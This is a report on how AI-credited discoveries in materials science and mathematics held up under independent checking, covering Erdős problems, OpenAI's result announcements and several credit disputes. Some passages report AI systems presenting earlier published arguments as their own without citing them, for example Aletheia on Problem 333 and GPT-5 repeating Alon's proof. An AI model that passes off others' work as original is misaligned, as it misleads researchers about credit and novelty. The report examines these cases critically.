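# How publicized AI scientific discovery claims fared under independent scrutiny

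## What a discovery claim asserts and how it can end

Since 2023, companies and university laboratories have announced many scientific results that they credit to artificial intelligence, including crystals, mathematical proofs, drug candidates and biological hypotheses. A discovery claim is a public statement that an AI system found, proved, designed or made something new to science. Independent scrutiny is checking by people who neither made the claim nor work for those who did. Outsiders have checked many such claims, with very mixed results, partly because a single announcement usually contains several claims.

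### Five assertions in one announcement

On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a system that predicts which arrangements of atoms form stable crystals. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals and identified 380,000 as the most stable. It made five separate claims: the predictions are correct, the crystals are new, some of them exist outside the computer, they matter for technology, and an AI found them.

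A prediction is correct here if the crystal is stable, meaning that its atoms could not reach a lower energy by rearranging into some other compound or mixture of compounds. Chemists plot the energy of every known compound of a set of elements against its composition and join the lowest points to form a boundary called the convex hull. A compound on the hull has nothing lower in energy to decompose into. All 2.2 million predictions lie below the hull as it stood before GNoME, but only 380,000 lie on the hull when it is redrawn to include the new crystals. Checking this claim means recomputing the energies, which DeepMind did itself with density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics.

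To show that a crystal is new, someone has to search databases and old journals and decide how far a compound must differ from related ones to count as new. An energy calculation cannot show this. Chemists disagree in practice about which compounds are new. The team at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported 41 new compounds, but critics objected that chemists had made some of them before, according to the Northwestern University magazine Helix (2026).

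As evidence that its predicted crystals exist, DeepMind relied on a literature search, which found that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of them, about 0.2% of the 380,000. *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024) gives a reason to doubt many of the others. The energy calculations describe crystals at effectively absolute zero and place similar metal atoms in fixed, separate positions. At furnace temperatures, such atoms very probably mix at random, so a predicted crystal may never be made even if its calculated energy is correct.

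A predicted compound can be credible and new without being useful. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries in DeepMind's database that contain promethium, actinium, protactinium or similarly scarce radioactive elements. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium, so engineers could not use a new actinium compound even if the prediction were perfectly accurate. The two chemists judged credibility, novelty and usefulness separately, and found "scant evidence" of compounds with all three.

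The AI's share in a finding is a matter of degree. Berkeley Lab (2023) noted in its announcement that researchers trained GNoME on data and workflows that the Materials Project, a public database, had developed over a decade. To report the AI's share in mathematics, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each result for autonomy (mainly human, collaborative or essentially autonomous) and for mathematical significance (five levels, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough). A highly autonomous result can have little significance. Aletheia, the team's system at DeepMind, is a research agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of research with little human direction. It solved four problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős essentially unaided, but the paper rates three of the solutions at the lowest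 level of significance and the fourth only one level higher. For a more substantial paper, on a model of how gas molecules fill a space, Aletheia supplied the strategy and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof.

### Labels for the outcome

Six labels cover the ways a checked claim can end. Each applies to the claim as its makers announced it, so a claim that would otherwise be confirmed counts as narrowed if even one of its assertions fails.

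| Label | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Outside checking supported the claim as announced. | A company announces a proof about networks. Two mathematicians elsewhere read every line and find no gap and no earlier proof. |
| Narrowed | Part of the claim stands, and its makers or checkers corrected or dropped the rest. | A laboratory announces twelve new catalysts. Chemists elsewhere manage to make nine, and the laboratory drops three. |
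| Reclassified | The result stands, but as something else. | A start-up announces a new antibiotic. It works, but a reader finds the same molecule, with the same effect, in a 1974 patent. |
| Withdrawn | The authors or the publisher took the claim back. | A team finds a bug in the code behind its predicted superconductor and withdraws the manuscript. |
| Failed | A test of the claim gave a negative result, whether or not anyone took the claim back. | An AI-designed drug does no better than a placebo, and the old press release stays online. |
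| Contested | Informed parties still disagree after checking. | One laboratory sees the predicted effect of a protein, another does not, and both stand by their data. |

A label describes the state of the evidence on a given date, and later work can change it. A contested claim can become confirmed if a third laboratory reproduces the result. Someone may also find that a confirmed proof had already been published in an older journal, in which case it is reclassified.

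### What the public record shows

Many claims reach the public before any outsider has read them closely. Researchers post a preprint, a manuscript put online before a journal has assessed it. In peer review, which comes later if at all, a journal editor asks a few specialists to advise on whether to publish the manuscript. Reviewers look for mistakes in the manuscript but seldom repeat the experiment. *Nature* published the A-Lab paper in November 2023, and a critical preprint followed in January, according to Chemistry World's *Are we rushing ahead with AI in the lab?* Replication is a stronger test for anything physical, because a separate team makes the material or runs the experiment again and checks whether it gets the same result.

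When a check finds a problem with a claim, the record it leaves depends on where the claim appeared. Journals have the most formal system. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) sets standards that many medical journals follow. Its *Corrections and Version Control* calls for a correction when a paper contains an error of fact. The journal publishes a notice detailing the changes, posts a new version and archives the old ones. The paper stays published, and its main conclusions stand. Matters of debate do not count as errors, so critics who raise them have to write letters or new papers.

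A retraction means that readers should not rely on the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics guidelines, summarized in COPE (2020), recommend retraction when editors have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, whether because of a major mistake or fabrication. They also recommend it for plagiarism, unauthorized use of data and a rigged review process. The updated guidelines add undisclosed involvement of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A retracted finding may therefore still be true, so the stated reason matters as much as the retraction itself. A rarer option, between correction and retraction, is for the journal to retract a paper with an honest but serious error and republish a repaired version that has passed a new review.

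Withdrawing a preprint is mostly up to its authors. On arXiv, the main preprint server for mathematics and physics, they add a new version marked "withdrawn" with a public reason, and earlier versions stay available in full, according to the server's guide *Withdrawing an article*. The biology server bioRxiv stamps a watermark on every earlier version. Its *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) says that bioRxiv lacks the resources to investigate complaints itself and refers them to the authors' institutions. Withdrawals are common enough that Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) could collect more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers with the comments explaining them.

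When a company stops developing a drug, nobody adds a notice to the paper that first described the molecule. The news appears in a press release, a financial report or a trial registry, where the sponsor may mark the trial as terminated and give a short reason. That reason can be money as easily as a negative result. The paper may still be entirely accurate, since it may have reported only that the molecule blocks a certain protein, not that it cures anyone. ICMJE asks researchers to publish negative and inconclusive findings too, but a reader who wants to know how a drug candidate fared has to look for the trial rather than a correction to the paper.

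These records exist only if somebody acts, so their absence does not confirm a claim. COPE advises editors against retraction while the evidence is inconclusive, so a seriously disputed paper can remain unretracted. An editor with doubts can publish an expression of concern in the meantime, but does not have to. Qualified readers may also be scarce. Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of mathematicians in the world could evaluate a solution to some research problems, and that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, mathematicians who had advised it on them called the release "the beginning, not the completion", Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

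### Leakage and attempt count

Readers need to know some things about how the AI reached a result that the result itself doesn't show. One is whether there was leakage, meaning that the AI's training data or inputs contained the answer or a strong hint of it. For instance, Feng and colleagues ran a model on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and cautioned that it might have seen the solutions, because its training data extended past the date of the contest. A leaked proof is still valid, but leakage weakens the claim that the AI did the work, and often the claim that the result is new.

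Leakage is hard to exclude. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of Erdős problems, reports that three of Aletheia's correct solutions matched ones already in print. The researchers read the logs of the system's reasoning and saw no sign of copying, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed the solutions during training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". People without access to such logs have even less evidence for judging whether a solution is new.

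The attempt count is the number of problems or candidates that a team tried, including those that gave nothing. The Erdős study is unusually open about it. Aletheia worked on 700 problems that a public database listed as open, and returned 212 answers that it judged potentially correct. Human graders could give a definite verdict on 200:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were technically correct, but 50 of these answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one.
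- 13 answered the intended question. Eight of those had solutions in the existing literature, which left five that seemed new.

"AI solves five open problems" and "AI solves five of 700, after experts sorted through 200 answers" describe the same work, but the second also shows roughly how much checking people had to do. Even the count of five was provisional. It had been nine before a longer search of the literature, and less than two weeks later the group's paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reported four.

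Companies often don't report how many problems they attempted. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results around 1 August 2026, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, the programmer Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. For its October release, OpenAI did report attempting about 4,000 problems to produce 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

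### Which cases count, and when they happened

This report includes a claim if it was widely reported and either someone outside the team checked it or somebody ran a decisive test. A drug company's own placebo-controlled trial can count as a decisive test, because a well-run trial can show that a drug doesn't work even when the company pays for it. Since the report leaves out claims that nobody checked, its share of confirmed cases is not an estimate of how often AI discovery claims in general are true.

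The first claims were about materials, and most of those released in 2026 were about mathematics. Patient trials of AI-designed drugs and laboratory tests of biological hypotheses took place over the same period but moved more slowly.

- **November 2023:** GNoME and the A-Lab.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI's announcement about its model GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems.
- **January 2026:** DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems.
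- **February 2026:** OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems, in OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).
- **May 2026:** an OpenAI model's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a statement about how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane.
- **August 2026:** the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, two of which drew complaints about uncited earlier work, as Scientific American reported.
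- **September 2026:** OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a dispute over who deserves the credit, which Kakaes, in *Transformation*, notes.
- **October 2026:** OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, three of which the company withdrew within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

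## Checking whether a mathematical result is new and its sources are credited

A mathematical result is new if nobody has proved it before, in any wording. Checking this can be harder than checking that the proof is correct. In their study of 700 Erdős problems, Feng and colleagues found that the longest and most arduous step was working out whether Aletheia's correct solutions were already in print and whether they answered the question Erdős had meant. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, can't show that a result is new, because a correct proof passes even if the theorem is old.

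A theorem can be new even if its proof depends on an idea from an earlier paper. If the proof doesn't cite that paper, readers will credit the idea to the AI.

### How a novelty check works

The checker starts by finding the original statement of the problem, because both databases and the people who pose problems sometimes misstate it. Aletheia correctly solved Problem 75 as stated in the main database of Erdős problems, which had copied it accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Outside experts then pointed out that this paper left out a condition Erdős had included in two others, a limit on the size of the infinite graph. Aletheia's team didn't count the solution.

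The next step is to search for the same result stated in different terms. Erdős's Problem 515 is whether, for certain functions of complex numbers, there is always a path to infinity along which a particular integral stays finite. A 1984 paper contains a proof of a more general result about what mathematicians call subharmonic functions. Erdős and his problem don't appear in it, and a search for the integral wouldn't find it. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe the case in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of trials of OpenAI's model. They had to read the 1984 paper closely to confirm that its definition of "subharmonic" was broad enough to cover Erdős's functions.

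Some solutions appear in passing remarks. Christian Pommerenke settled Problem 1043 in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the official reviewer of his paper overlooked the comment, and most of the argument was in an earlier paper he had written in German. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai answered Problem 1089 in an offhand remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

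The third step is to ask specialists, who can recognize such results when a search would miss them. The DeepMind team consulted outside experts whenever a solution was correct but its novelty was unclear. Experts may also know of unpublished results, which a literature search can't rule out. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions that still look new, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but hadn't thought them important enough to write up.

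The last step is another search, this time with an AI. Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each problem's web page, or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution even though the page said "open". This is useful for problems like 339, which comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has roughly 700 citations, too many to sort through by hand. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first query. The references were generally accurate and easy to verify, although the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

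A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, but people can repeat it with different models and record the results. Thomas Bloom, the University of Manchester mathematician who runs the database, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, have posted failed searches on the problem pages. Sawhney and Sellke call a failed search a "soft certificate" that the solution probably isn't in the published literature.

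Keeping this search separate from the conversation that produced the proof is important. In the same collection, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 about a problem on error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong arguments, the model produced an elegant proof that a certain quantity is at least half of *n*, the size of the network in the problem. They then found a construction showing that this bound is exact. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same exact answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's argument was identical to his. GPT-5 hadn't mentioned Alon, but GPT-5 Pro found his paper when the researchers asked it the question anew.

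Even after a thorough search, people can disagree about whether a result is new, since a proof can be new when the theorem isn't. After an AI solved Problem 281, someone found an older solution that used a different argument. Feng and colleagues include the problem in their table of novel AI results but also name it as one that turned out to duplicate existing literature.

### "Open" problems that already had solutions

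Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems in 2023, for his own use. His website, erdosproblems.com, labels each problem with a status, roughly "open" or "solved". At the end of October 2025, it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Bloom says "open" means only that he personally doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. Sawhney and Sellke similarly say it means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. As a graduate student, Sawhney himself spent time on Problem 490 before he came across a 1976 solution with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

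In October 2025, Sellke posted about ten Erdős problems "listed as open" for which GPT-5 had found answers, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

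The claim is a clear case of reclassification because the solutions were real but other people had published them. OpenAI's paper the following month describes the work accurately, listing ten problems for which GPT-5 located published solutions and ten more for which it located partial progress by other people. The model contributed a new idea only to Problem 848, which mathematicians settled by combining that idea with suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site. Bloom called the search itself "already useful and impressive enough".

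### Problems 333, 397 and 728

Two months later, people who wanted a new solution ran into the same difficulty. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Early on Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333. He wrote that, as far as he and Price knew, it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

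Problem 333 concerns sets of whole numbers whose share of the numbers up to *N* shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. The question is whether, for every such set *A*, there is a set *B* with far fewer than √*N* members up to *N* such that every member of *A* is a sum of two members of *B*. The answer is no. This follows from a theorem by Erdős and Donald Newman about finite sets, once it is extended to infinite sets by a standard method. Erdős and Ronald Graham published the question in 1980, three years after the theorem.

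The correction came quickly partly because DeepMind happened to have run Aletheia on the same problem in early December. The system had found the 1977 paper, so DeepMind's team already knew the answer when Barreto posted. But Aletheia's output presented the old argument as if deriving it and cited the paper only in the last line. Barreto admitted the mistake, writing that it was the second time he had made it and that it was "quite gut-wrenching". He asked other users to search the literature more thoroughly.

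Problem 397 took longer to trace. Aletheia found a simple counterexample in December, and GPT-5.2 Pro later found the same one independently, working with Aristotle, a proof-checking system from the start-up Harmonic. Someone noticed only afterwards that the problem was nearly identical to one set for high-school students, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies as Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. People looking for a solution to a research problem from 1980 had little reason to check a high-school competition.

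By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro to Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Barreto used Aristotle to certify the logic. Unlike with Problem 333, nobody could find an earlier proof, so the claim to novelty held. That search could not show whether the proof needed a new idea, and its originality was more limited. Barreto, who co-wrote the DeepMind study, stresses there that the argument closely follows earlier human work, and according to the paper it appears to be inspired by the number theorist Carl Pomerance. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as open but minor, and within reach of known methods.

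### DeepMind's run over 700 problems

These were problems people had chosen to announce. DeepMind's run of Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked as open gives a fuller picture. Aletheia put forward 212 answers, of which only 13 correctly addressed the question Erdős had meant.

The automated part ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, then quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, at the risk of some hasty judgments. A smaller group of specialists reviewed the 27 carefully.

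By 5 February 2026, only four of the 13 correct answers still seemed new. Two are complete solutions, to Problems 652 and 1051, and two each answer one part of a multi-part problem, 654 and 1040. The other nine were already in the literature. Aletheia found and cited the published solution for five of them, and produced its own solution for the other four, for which people later found earlier solutions.

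The count of new solutions had already fallen from nine to five before the paper appeared in January. Quanta, the group's later paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, and a post by Google DeepMind (2026) all give the revised figure of four. None of the decreases came from an error in a proof. However, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey that draws on data from as late as September 2026, still gives the older count of five new solutions and eight old ones.

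The solution that changed category was to Problem 935, which is about how much of a product of consecutive whole numbers consists of repeated prime factors. Aletheia had answered the second of the problem's three questions. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, pointed out that this question was almost identical to one in Problem 367. He had posted the same construction on that problem's page on 20 November 2025, less than two weeks before the run. The team checked Aletheia's logs and found that it hadn't opened the page, and the comment was too recent to be in the training data. So Aletheia very probably found the construction independently, but it wasn't the first to find it.

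Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 is more suspicious. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper containing the Bannais' remark, but its reasoning mentions the paper's sequel many times. The team thinks this is very likely a case of the "subconscious plagiarism" that checking logs can't rule out.

Feng and colleagues say that mathematicians rarely duplicate each other's results this often. They suggest that many of the AI's solutions are so simple that they would have drawn little attention if a human had found them, and that earlier versions are easy to miss for the same reason. Many of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. Even the new solution to Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The solution to Problem 1051 did lead to a research paper, after mathematicians and AI systems generalized it together.

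### Nine of 353, and Tao's wiki

In May 2026 a different DeepMind team announced that its best agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems", at a few hundred dollars per problem. The agent worked in Lean, so the team could attempt only problems that someone had already translated into that language. The number of open problems resolved was in doubt, though the correctness of the results was not.

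Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went through the nine. The 353 items were statements rather than whole problems, since the collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants. The nine solved statements came from seven problems:

- Four problems were unambiguously resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846.
- Problem 741 now counts as solved on Bloom's site, but its first part uses the word "density", which has several technical meanings. The agent settled two of them, and one remains open.
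- The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12, which therefore remains open.
- For Problem 138 it settled only a variant, also posed by Erdős, and the main problem remains open.

"Nine of 353" is a fair count of formal statements, but a reader who takes it as a count of Erdős problems will think the agent solved more than it did.

People who want a running total usually turn to the wiki that Tao set up to track AI work on the Erdős problems, but this community record is easy to misuse as a measure of success. The survey *From Solvers to Research* calls it an observational register of mixed activity, and counts problems and entries separately because one problem can appear in several rows. The wiki can also be out of date. When it was consulted for the survey on 4 September 2026, its latest data were dated 30 June, too early to include the three Erdős problems that OpenAI solved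 in August. Quanta reports that Tao has since stepped away from the Erdős problem community to concentrate on other work.

The larger difficulty is that attempt counts are usually missing. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarize, Tao said of AI results in general that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also pointed to undisclosed costs and human guidance, and to contamination. Contamination is a broader term than leakage, and ranges from repeating a published solution to recombining known techniques in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. It can be hard to tell where a given proof falls in that range.

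Adamczewski, who works at the research group Epoch AI, and Bloom tried to avoid most of these difficulties by fixing the list of problems in advance. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 he judged hardest and most interesting. They gave each of five AI models one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. Mathematicians have studied most of these problems a great deal in recent decades, so a forgotten solution is less likely than for an obscure problem like 397. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a successful proof still might not contain a new idea.

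Bloom had earlier criticized using his list to measure AI progress, because many of the problems AI solved were obscure. He makes an exception for three that were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers: the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, and Problems 146 and 183, which were among the company's ten results in August.

### Uncited ideas in OpenAI's ten results

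Problems as well known as these are unlikely to have a forgotten solution, but other people have usually done some of the work needed to solve them. After OpenAI published its ten results on 1 August 2026, specialists began to complain that it had taken ideas from recent papers without proper credit. They did not dispute the theorems, each of which came with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean.

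One of the ten concerns sphere packing, the question of how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. OpenAI's model, a version of Astra, lowered the best known upper limit on the density. The work builds on Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies's method of deriving such a limit from a function with certain properties. Astra's proof studies these functions with the Mellin transform, a standard tool for rewriting a function in terms of powers of its variable. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, writes in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that OpenAI presented this step as the first new idea of the work. Miller had used it prominently in a 2016 paper with Cohn.

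Miller says he was "deeply impressed" by the result but objects to the missing reference. He writes that his 2016 paper was the first Google result for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" until OpenAI's own posting overtook it an hour later. He suggests that OpenAI may have been careless about citations, or that its model may have absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer identify an idea's source. He had tried to contact the company and was still waiting for a response on 16 August.

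It is unclear whether OpenAI cited the paper at all. Miller wrote on 3 August that it had not. A later post on the blog flyingpenguin, *ThanksNOTgiving*, reports that OpenAI's paper cites it once, for a preliminary step rather than for the argument in dispute. Between the two accounts, OpenAI said it would make small updates, so they may describe different versions. The complaint about the main argument applies in either case.

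The second dispute concerns group theory, the study of abstract systems of symmetries. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, meaning that simpler, finite groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra constructed one that isn't. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, which flyingpenguin identifies as one by Gábor Kun in 2016 and one by Kun and Andreas Thom in 2019. Thom described the result as "creative and at the same time elementary". Here the main problem was that OpenAI's announcement said the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", which the two papers contradicted.

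Miller made the more serious charge, telling Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately disregarding earlier work and that the pattern "points to research misconduct". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, instead criticized the company's publicity, which he said aimed to sound as impressive as possible. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the ideas in the paper. The two were discussing different results, and both could be right. There is good evidence that credit is missing, because anyone can compare the passages in the sphere-packing papers. The evidence that OpenAI omitted it deliberately is much weaker, since Miller himself considered that the model might be unable to trace its sources.

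OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It also removed the claim about a decade without progress from its announcement. The theorems stand, but the announcement counts as narrowed because of that removal. The misconduct charge remains contested.

This reflects a disagreement about what responsibility covers. In its announcement, OpenAI accepts responsibility for correctness and argues that naming human authors would misrepresent how an AI-generated proof came about. Feng and colleagues hold that a mathematics paper should have human authors because someone must also answer for its attributions, which no formal check can guarantee. Most academic publishers do not allow an AI tool to be listed as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, according to *Authorship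 in the AI Age* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI put only the company's name on its unit-distance paper, which makes it hard to know whom to ask about a missing citation.

Thom later raised a different concern, about his private ChatGPT sessions. According to Notebookcheck, he asked two OpenAI researchers whether the sessions had gone into the training data behind the non-sofic result, and says the answer he got was misleading. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. A literature search can't test this suspicion, because only Thom and OpenAI can see the conversations that may have been the source.

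### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The same suspicion was central to a larger dispute in September 2026. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, forming a singularity. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million award. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems and had not yet published.

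Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had raced down a research direction it learned about from his work with Alpöge. He also asked whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, could have contributed. He alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pushed to keep Alpöge off a paper because of his employer. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck asked him, "Why would you ruin your career?"

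According to OpenAI, its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the rumour was about Anthropic's models and that the company had been curious whether its own could do the same. In the company's timeline, which Willison quotes, the agents reached their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Executives told reporters that roughly 10,000 agents had taken part and that the work cost millions of dollars.

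OpenAI denies copying and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked at the pair's user data. Altman wrote that the two approaches appear to be different. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*, a post from OpenAI adds that the two sides' results on the Euler equations, a version of the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids without friction, are different statements. One is about a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and the other is about a fluid without one.

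The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the dispute suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that news of other people's progress prompted its effort. Such news is valuable even without details, because a company with a large computing budget learns from it that a solution may be within reach. OpenAI was also open about its position on authorship. According to Willison, it offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because his employer is a competitor. This supports part of Buckmaster's account, but not his report of what Bubeck said to him.

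Whether any of the pair's ideas reached OpenAI's model remains in dispute. Specialists can compare the two proofs line by line, and a close match in an unusual step would be evidence against the company. A difference would be weaker evidence in its favour, since a model can use a hint and still finish the argument in another way. Training data are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely.

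## Checking a proof or derivation by expert reading

A mathematical result can be new and properly credited but still wrong. Mathematicians traditionally check for errors by having an expert read the proof, and physicists check derivations, the chains of calculation behind their formulas, in much the same way.

### What a reader does with a long proof

The reader first compares the theorem with the original question, because a flawless proof can answer the wrong question. Most of Aletheia's technically correct solutions did so. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which presents an automated proof checker, makes this comparison a separate step before any checking of the argument.

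Next, the reader tries special cases that are easy to work out by hand. Suppose a paper gives a formula for the largest number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane. Three points have at most three such pairs, when they form an equilateral triangle with sides one unit long. Four points have at most five, when they form two of these triangles sharing a side. If the formula gives any other number for three or four points, the proof contains a mistake, even if the reader hasn't found it. A formula that passes can still fail for larger *n*.

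The slowest part is often checking the theorems that the proof takes from other work. A theorem applies only when all its conditions hold, so the reader has to look up the original source, list the conditions and find where the new proof establishes each one. If a step relies on another recent paper, the reader must check that paper too, along with any unchecked papers it relies on.

This checking takes scarce experts days or longer, and they still miss errors. An expert who knows how an argument should go can easily read the correct sign or constant into a line that has the wrong one. Two papers may define the same quantity with opposite signs, so a proof that combines their results without converting between them can be wrong even if both papers are correct. Readers are also likely to accept the parts of a proof outside their own field without checking them.

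### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI systems made up of ten questions from their own research. They knew the answers but had never shared the questions publicly, so the AI systems were unlikely to have seen them before. The mathematicians kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems. Experts had to read the submitted answers to check them. Terence Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes the project as an independent assessment of AI on "genuinely novel mathematics".

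OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February, the day after the official solutions came out. It first thought that six of them (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct. After reading the official commentary and other people's analysis, it concluded that its proof for problem 2 was wrong, though its announcement didn't describe the error. OpenAI wrote on 20 February that the other five had "a high chance of being correct", while several of the remaining attempts were still under review.

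The claim therefore narrows from six problems to five. The five are OpenAI's own estimate, based on feedback from experts, because the First Proof team didn't grade anyone's work. After experts commented on some of the proofs, OpenAI's researchers asked the model to expand or clarify certain passages. For some problems they picked the best of a few attempts, and they sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. The model was still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued.

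Others besides OpenAI had to revise their views. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the official answers were out, experts began to question several solutions that had at first looked credible, and that proper vetting would take days.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the first round as an informal experiment, without rules for the participants or grades for the solutions. For the second round, the organizers tested and graded four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams had built on publicly available models. Two or three mathematicians refereed the proofs. The developers of the automated checker later used these referee reports to test their software. On the organizers' advice, they left out one of the four systems, whose proofs each contained a large number of errors.

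### The unit-distance counterexample

In May 2026, before announcing that one of its models had found a counterexample to the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, OpenAI brought in nine outside mathematicians as expert readers. Their companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), contains a shorter proof that people had worked through themselves, along with the mathematicians' individual comments on what the model had done.

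Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs: *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. This exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount. The model found arrangements, with more and more points, that do. In the example that the nine mathematicians worked out, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but this still contradicts the conjecture because the excess does not shrink as points are added.

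The construction generalizes the grid. The grid's points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger and larger number systems called number fields. Each of these systems contains a great many numbers of length exactly 1. Adding one of them to a point often gives another point of the arrangement, and the two points are then one unit apart, as required.

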